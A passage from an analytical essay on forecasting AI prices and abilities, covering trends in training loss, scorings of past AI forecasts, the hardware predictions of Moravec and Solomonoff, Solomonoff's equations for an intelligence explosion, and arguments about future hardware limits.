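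Loss measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much its developer spent on training. A larger training run also lowers loss, so the speed-up doesn't mean that AI became cheaper seven times as fast. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, and METR's range for the speed-up runs from fourfold to tenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of test text was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, which may distort the comparison.

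gw (2026) argues for a less exciting explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had trouble enlarging its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and may soon flatten. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

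Those models improved enormously over the same years, and the measure misses much of that improvement. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

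The estimates by Gundlach and by Ho are the useful ones for forecasting prices, because both hold ability fixed. Their estimates of threefold a year for running a model and sixfold for training one may not conflict, because the margins of error are wide.

### Who underestimated AI?

Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, later scored his own and other people's forecasts against the 18 months of progress that followed. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little:

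| Group | Todd's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with the best records on world events) | Far too slow | $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, a level they passed by July |
| General public | Far too slow | Expected lower scores than Todd did on a hard programming test, and models beat even his forecast a year early |
| AI researchers | Too slow | A median guess of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which it seems to have done in September 2026 |
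| Todd himself | Mostly too slow | 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, against an actual 94 percent by September |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast | What they expected in 6 months took 6 to 18 |

Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, and he attributes many of his errors to that decision. Cost forecasts based on short records also go wrong because forecasters can't tell whether a recent trend will last.

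Todd's examples come from a period of unusually fast AI progress, and one such burst can make many forecasts look slow at once. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. More important here, his examples are about ability and revenue, not price. A forecaster can underestimate revenue while being right about price, because revenue also depends on the quantity sold. If the price of a token halves and customers buy four times as many, revenue doubles.

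Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

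AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite picture from Todd's. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August, it marked four as missed, all of them too optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei expected it to write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The site collects the most publicized predictions it can find, which tend to be bold. People therefore seem to underestimate AI if one scores only surveys of experts, and to overestimate it if one scores only famous executives.

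### Forecasts of price

Price forecasts with a number and a date are as rare for AI as they were for the car. Two forecasts from 2024 show what people in the industry expected. *Falling LLM token prices and what they mean for AI companies*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, appeared soon after the open model Llama 3.1 405B was released that July. Its author was confident that prices would keep falling rapidly.

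The essay based its prediction on the better semiconductors, smaller models and more efficient methods that chip designers and software companies were already planning. The prediction soon proved right. In July 2024 the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond cost $3.50 per million tokens, and by December a model that matched it cost $0.12.

Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm a16z was more cautious that year. He expected prices to keep falling but thought the rate might slow, because some sources of savings, such as storing a model's numbers with fewer digits, might be running out. Prices did keep falling. Gundlach and colleagues found slower falls from April 2024 onward than Epoch AI had found for earlier years, but they measured prices differently, so this is weak support for a slowdown. Neither forecast included a number, so both would have counted as correct whether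 prices fell by half or by 99 percent.

A simple hindcast shows how a numerical forecast might have done. Suppose that someone took the first price for a given score and a later one, worked out the rate of decline, and extended it. Epoch AI's prices allow two such tests:

| | GPT-3's score on MMLU | GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First price | $60 in November 2021 | $37.50 in March 2023 |
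| Price on the forecast date | $20 in September 2022 | $0.50 in March 2024 |
| Forecast | $1.06 in October 2024 | $0.016 in December 2024 |
| Actual price | $0.07 | $0.12 |
| Error | 15 times too high | 7.5 times too low |

Both forecasters would have had less than a year of price data. Both would have correctly predicted a large fall, but one would have greatly underestimated and the other greatly overestimated its size.

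## What do the three cases justify saying about future AI?

Researchers have only about five years of prices for AI language models, so forecasting decades ahead requires a longer record. In 1985 Solomonoff used the falling cost of computing to predict when machines would have human abilities, and the roboticist Hans Moravec did the same in 1998. Most of the dates they predicted have now passed, so researchers can check their forecasts of hardware and of ability separately.

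### The price of a brain's worth of computing

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. A retina does this at a million points ten times a second, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to match it. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach that speed before 2030.

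The date depended heavily on the pace he chose. By his account, the machines that ran individual AI programs had reached 500 MIPS by 1998, which left between 17 and 18 doublings to go. Computer performance was then doubling every 12 months, a pace that would have completed those doublings around 2016. Doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and doubling every two years gives 2033. He said the present rate led to the 2020s, but that date allows for some slowdown.

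He was right about speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 1998 money. It can do about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is 83 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. This comparison makes his prediction look somewhat more accurate than it was, because the card reaches that speed only on work that splits into thousands of parallel parts, and a home computer's main processor is far slower.

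He was wrong about memory. He expected computers to keep having about a megabyte of memory per MIPS, as they had since the 1940s, so his $1,000 machine needed 100 terabytes. The card has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less. Even at $2 a gigabyte, 100 terabytes of working memory would cost $200,000.

He also predicted the wrong inventions, though a trend line gave him roughly the right date for processing power. He expected chips to include components based on quantum interference within about a decade, but chipmakers reached that processing power with ordinary silicon transistors working in parallel.

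Solomonoff's forecast is harder to score because he never said how many calculations a second a brain performs. He guessed that the hardware would cost $10 million in 1985 and, with the cost halving every four years, about $10,000 in 2025. Moravec recalled that a workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. At that price, $10 million bought 1,000 MIPS. By Moravec's estimates, that is enough to match one retina, and the hardware to match a whole brain would have cost $1 trillion.

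So Solomonoff's starting estimate of the cost was about 100,000 times too low. He also expected the cost to fall much more slowly than it did. He thought a thousandfold reduction would take forty years, but by Nordhaus's figures it took only ten, from 1985 to 1995. Measured by the price of the graphics card and adjusted for inflation, the cost of a brain's worth of processing fell more than a billionfold between 1985 and 2022. His two errors nearly cancelled, leaving his price for 2025 only about 15 times too high, so someone who checked only that price would think he had understood the trend.

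### From hardware to ability

Solomonoff believed AI needed a general theory of problem solving as well as cheap hardware. He thought the theory would most likely take between 2 and 25 years. The table adds up the intervals he gave.

| Milestone | Date he thought likely | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1987–2010 | No theory that developers of current systems rely on |
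| A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | 1992–2020 | Language models, in the early 2020s |
| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 1992–2020 | Small examples from 2016, much more by 2026 |
| Problem solving near the human level in mathematics, science and industry | A few years later | Reached in mathematics by 2026, less clear elsewhere |

The abilities arrived at or just after the late end of his ranges, so he did better on ability than on the rate at which computing would get cheaper. But his ranges were wide, and he was wrong about the obstacle. Language models learned to read without the general theory that he called the critical bottleneck. (He did allow that something "superficially like" human-level ability might come without one, and he was right that machines would have to learn English instead of having people program its rules.)

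Moravec described human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic and memorisation were the lowlands, already under water, and chess and theorem proving were the foothills. Movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people were the peaks, which he expected the water to cover by about 2048. That date is still two decades away, but we can already check the order. Computers mastered theorem proving early, as he expected, and AI has now solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI mastered conversation, which he put near the top, at about the same time, well before skilled manual work.

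Turing was nearly right about memory, but his date for machine conversation was about 25 years too early. He is the third forecaster here whose errors about hardware had little to do with his errors about ability. So even a good forecast of computing costs leaves the date of a given ability uncertain by decades.

### When machines join the research

Solomonoff also modelled what would happen once machines could do computer science. He used *c* for the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and *x* for the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on research machines, and *R* = 1 means that a year's money would buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices. His two assumptions were:

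dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Under the first, the community grows with spending and with the computing each dollar buys. Under the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. With *c* fixed at 1, computing per dollar should double every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Combining them takes three steps:

1. Since d(ln x) is dx/x, the second equation can be written as dx/dt = A · c · x.
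2. Dividing the first equation by this gives dc/dx = R/(A · c), so c · dc = (R/A) · dx.
3. Adding up both sides from the start, where c and x are 1, gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A) · (x − 1). Therefore R · x = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Putting this back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once *c* is large, almost all the growth comes from the c² term. A community twice as large then grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 10 to 20 takes about seven months, and going from 20 to 40 takes about three and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because their durations shrink like the terms of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never add up to more than 1.

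The time to infinity is the integral of dc ÷ (A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from 1 upward. It comes to about 4.5 years for *R* = 1, 11.0 for *R* = 0.1 and 21.4 for *R* = 0.01. The printed times are 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, each about a tenth of a year too long. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeats them, but the error is too small to matter. When *R* is 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and about one more to reach a hundredfold, and all further growth happens in the last six weeks.

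The feedback in the second equation produces this result. If machines added to the community but did not speed up the fall in cost, computing per dollar would keep doubling every four years. With *R* at 0.1, the full model reaches infinity after 11 years, but without the feedback the community would be only about four times its original size by then.

Diminishing returns alone prevent the explosion only if they are severe. If progress gets harder as computing gets cheaper, the second equation might become d(ln x)/dt = A · c/x^β, and *c* still becomes infinite as long as β is below 1. At β = 1, the number of researchers would have to double with every doubling of computing per dollar to keep progress steady. Chips never became that hard to improve, since the number of components on a chip rose nearly a millionfold in the 42 years after 1975, clearly without a similar increase in the number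 of chip engineers.

Delay is a stronger objection. The equations assume that each improvement adds researchers immediately, but engineers need years to design a chip and build a factory for it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that this kind of growth reaches infinity only if the time for each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a new generation always takes at least six months, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth would then stay finite, though it could still be faster than exponential.

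Actual spending supports the same conclusion. Solomonoff assumed that $100 million would buy machines equal to 10,000 computer scientists, and that people would spend $10 million a year. At $10 billion a year, *R* would be 100 and his equations would reach infinity in about six months. AI companies already spend more than $10 billion a year. Either their machines do not yet equal his artificial scientists, or money cannot produce progress as fast as the equations assume, and probably both are true.

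None of the three technologies did the research to improve itself. Computers came closest, because engineers used them to design the next computers, and Moravec reported that the time between generations fell from two years to under nine months as design became more automated. But people still chose the problems and did the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that AI systems have already found faster ways to multiply matrices and written code for their successors. The history of cars and chips includes no measurement of how strong the feedback can become when a technology helps research its own improvement.

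### When was AI's breakthrough?

The argument from the three cases begins with a founding breakthrough, and AI has several candidates. Solomonoff dated modern AI to a 1956 summer meeting he attended at Dartmouth College. That meeting launched the field but produced no working method that others could make cheaper. Many people would now choose the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models use.

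In 2006, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed AIXI as a third candidate in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. AIXI is an ideal learner that theorists had described around 2000. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its surroundings behave, weighs those hypotheses, and takes the actions that promise the most reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but Schmidhuber considered AIXI the first mathematically sound theory of AI. Of the three candidates, it comes closest to a revolution in Kuhn's sense, and it has had the least visible effect on what AI costs.

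The forecast depends on which starting date we choose for AI, because the analogy includes the delay between a breakthrough and cheap production. The Model T came 22 years after Benz's patent, and the planar process came 12 years after the transistor. If we count from 2017, AI is nine years in, and the main savings might still be ahead. If we count from 1956, AI is 70 years in, and by that age cars and chips had already seen most of their price falls.

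Even experts on the history of a single field disagree about which changes count as breakthroughs. Schmidhuber listed the mechanical calculator of 1623, Charles Babbage's designs of the 1830s, the theory and first machines of 1931–41, and the World Wide Web in 1990. Each gap was about half the one before, so he expected another radical change by 2015 and a convergence between 2030 and 2040. His list omits the transistor, and he called the progress from relays to tubes to chips "rather predictable", though it is a standard example of unforeseeable change. He also asked whether the gaps seem to shrink only because people remember more of recent history. Sandberg raises the same worry about all such lists and adds that it is easy to pick events that fit a pattern.

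### Wider use or new abilities?

The Model T reached more people as its price fell from $850, but it could do nothing new. The car is therefore mostly useful for predicting how widely people will use AI. Lower costs could also lead to AI with new abilities, because developers can spend the savings on larger models.

Moravec gave evidence for this from robot vision. At 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could track grey patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text also improved with computing power. In the late 1980s they ran at about 10 MIPS and recognised letters by features that programmers had defined by hand. At 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He argued that AI had seemed to make no progress from 1960 to 1990 because shrinking budgets had offset the falling price of machines, leaving researchers with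 about 1 MIPS throughout.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in comments printed with the essay, that its examples were a biased sample. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had instead chosen problems that they thought depended on knowledge, and he saw no reason to expect faster computers to solve those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computing and accumulated knowledge.

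Language models have since shown that he was right about much of this, because answering questions about law or medicine depends on knowledge about as much as any task can. Developers used cheap computing to extract the knowledge from text, so nobody had to type it in. But cheap computing was not the only cause. In the measurements of the last few years, only about half of the progress on one science test came with higher spending per run.

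Moravec also foresaw that companies would do the training on large computers at the factory, and that customers would run copies on modest machines. He suggested factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the machine in a robot. A training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days needs about 120,000 times the power he assigned to a brain. Use thus became cheaper, as the three cases would have led him to predict, but training was far more expensive than he expected.

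### Could hardware bring another surprise?

The laws of physics require a computer to use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature. An H100 chip that draws 700 watts uses about 600 million times that much for each arithmetic operation, though one operation erases many bits. Chips are therefore still far from the physical limit, but engineers may never get near it, and the cost of a transistor has already stopped falling for most buyers.

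Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that unexpected hardware will not keep the trend going. They wrote the essay for a contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They put the chance of an unforeseen tenfold gain from transistors by 2043 at under 1 percent. They reason that new chip technologies take decades to get from the laboratory to the factory, so any that will matter in 2043 should already be visible. Printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, for example, took more than thirty years to get from the first experiments in the 1980s to mass production.

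Moravec's history of chips partly supports this. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips were close to their limits. Research laboratories had had solutions to their problems for years, but the people who ran the factories barely noticed them. Moravec's own choice of quantum components shows that it is also hard to tell which promising laboratory devices will work. A forecaster who looks in laboratories can probably learn how good hardware might become in twenty years, but not how good it will be.

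Better methods could lower the cost of AI even if hardware did not improve, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that reducing the computation needed is the most likely way to do it. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1 likely*, an online discussion of their essay, a critic replied that thousandfold improvements over 20 years "seem common" in both software and machine learning. That averages about 1.4-fold a year, well below the threefold a year that researchers have since attributed to better methods.

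The essay gave 16 percent odds that human-level work would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043. By its estimate, that requires hardware and software together to improve by a factor of about 100,000, or 1.8-fold a year for 20 years. At threefold a year, the improvement would take between ten and eleven years. At 1.7-fold, the rate at which the easiest scores on the science test became cheaper, it would take almost 22 years and just miss the deadline. The rates measured since 2023 make the 16 percent look too low, but they come from tests and cover too few years to settle what will happen by 2043.

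The starting point is even less certain than the rate. The critic read the essay as saying that imitating one signal at one synapse (a connection between nerve cells) would take 1 million to 10 million operations. Moravec's figure works out at about one instruction per synapse per second. If a synapse carries about one signal a second, the two estimates of a brain's computing power differ by a factor of at least a million, or about 13 years of progress at threefold a year. The critic found the higher figure hard to believe because it would make GPT-3 comparable to a brain with about 1,000 neurons. The respondent defending the essay denied holding that view of GPT-3 or thinking that AI must simulate neurons precisely.

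They also disagreed about how to combine uncertainties. The essay multiplies ten probabilities, from 16 to 95 percent, and gets 0.4 percent. The critic compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the true chance is 1 in 2. The defence was that each probability is conditional on success at the previous steps, so multiplying them is valid.

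The essay's multiplication is valid, but its list of steps may be wrong, because savings from one source have often replaced savings from another. When processors stopped getting faster, manufacturers put several on a chip, and when transistors stopped getting cheaper, better methods kept lowering the price of AI. Nuclear power is the counterexample, because improvements in the reactor could not make up for the cost of building the plant. The essay also lists cheap robots as a requirement, and savings on computation would not make up for a lack of them.

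### Three conclusions people draw

The cost of computing has not fallen steadily, yet some people conclude that progress will follow the trend line. Schmidhuber assumed that computing would keep improving about a thousandfold every decade, so that by 2030–40 a single machine would approach the power of all human brains together. At 100 million MIPS a brain, such a machine would need the equivalent of about two billion H100s. *122 years of moores law tesla ai update* (2021), a blog post about chips for neural networks, argues that the best assumption for business planning is that Moore's law will continue for 20 years as it has for 120. But Nordhaus found almost no fall in the cost of computing during the first 40 of those years, and the price of a transistor had been flat for most buyers for nearly a decade when the post appeared.

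A steady trend is also weak evidence about whether machines are about to speed it up. In one of Moravec's later models, which Sandberg describes, people and computers both add to the knowledge that makes computers faster. If human effort alone would double computer speed every two years, then computers are less than 1 percent faster than the steady trend 14 years before the model's speed becomes infinite, and 55 percent faster three years before. A line fitted to the earlier data would therefore fit very well without showing that growth was about to accelerate.

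Others expect progress to be faster than forecasts suggest. Todd's 2026 review, for example, found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The histories of the car and the computer strongly support expecting people to buy more than forecast. Price forecasts, however, have been wrong in both directions. They were far too high for solar power and far too low for nuclear power.

People can easily overcorrect for past pessimism. Solomonoff had shortened his halving time by his 2006 lecture, where he said he would be "much surprised" if the singularity, the point at which his equations reach infinity, took as long as 20 years. Those 20 years have passed without the singularity he expected.

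Finally, forecasts about AI could be wrong by a large margin in either direction. In the online discussion, the person replying to the critic said that researchers have often been overconfident about the pace of AI progress, while other people have been overconfident that things would not happen which then did. The three cases fit this point best on price. A forecaster should start from the current rate of decline, because rates usually persist for a while, and then allow for an error of tenfold or more within a few years, given the short record of AI prices. The forecast range should also include the possibility that prices stop falling, as they did for transistors.

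The three cases justify leaning towards higher forecasts of demand for AI than seem reasonable at today's prices. They justify saying very little about new abilities, because a car or a transistor does the same job when it becomes cheaper. A forecast that AI will soon do most AI research has to rest on evidence about AI, since the price history of cars, computers and chips can't confirm it or rule it out.
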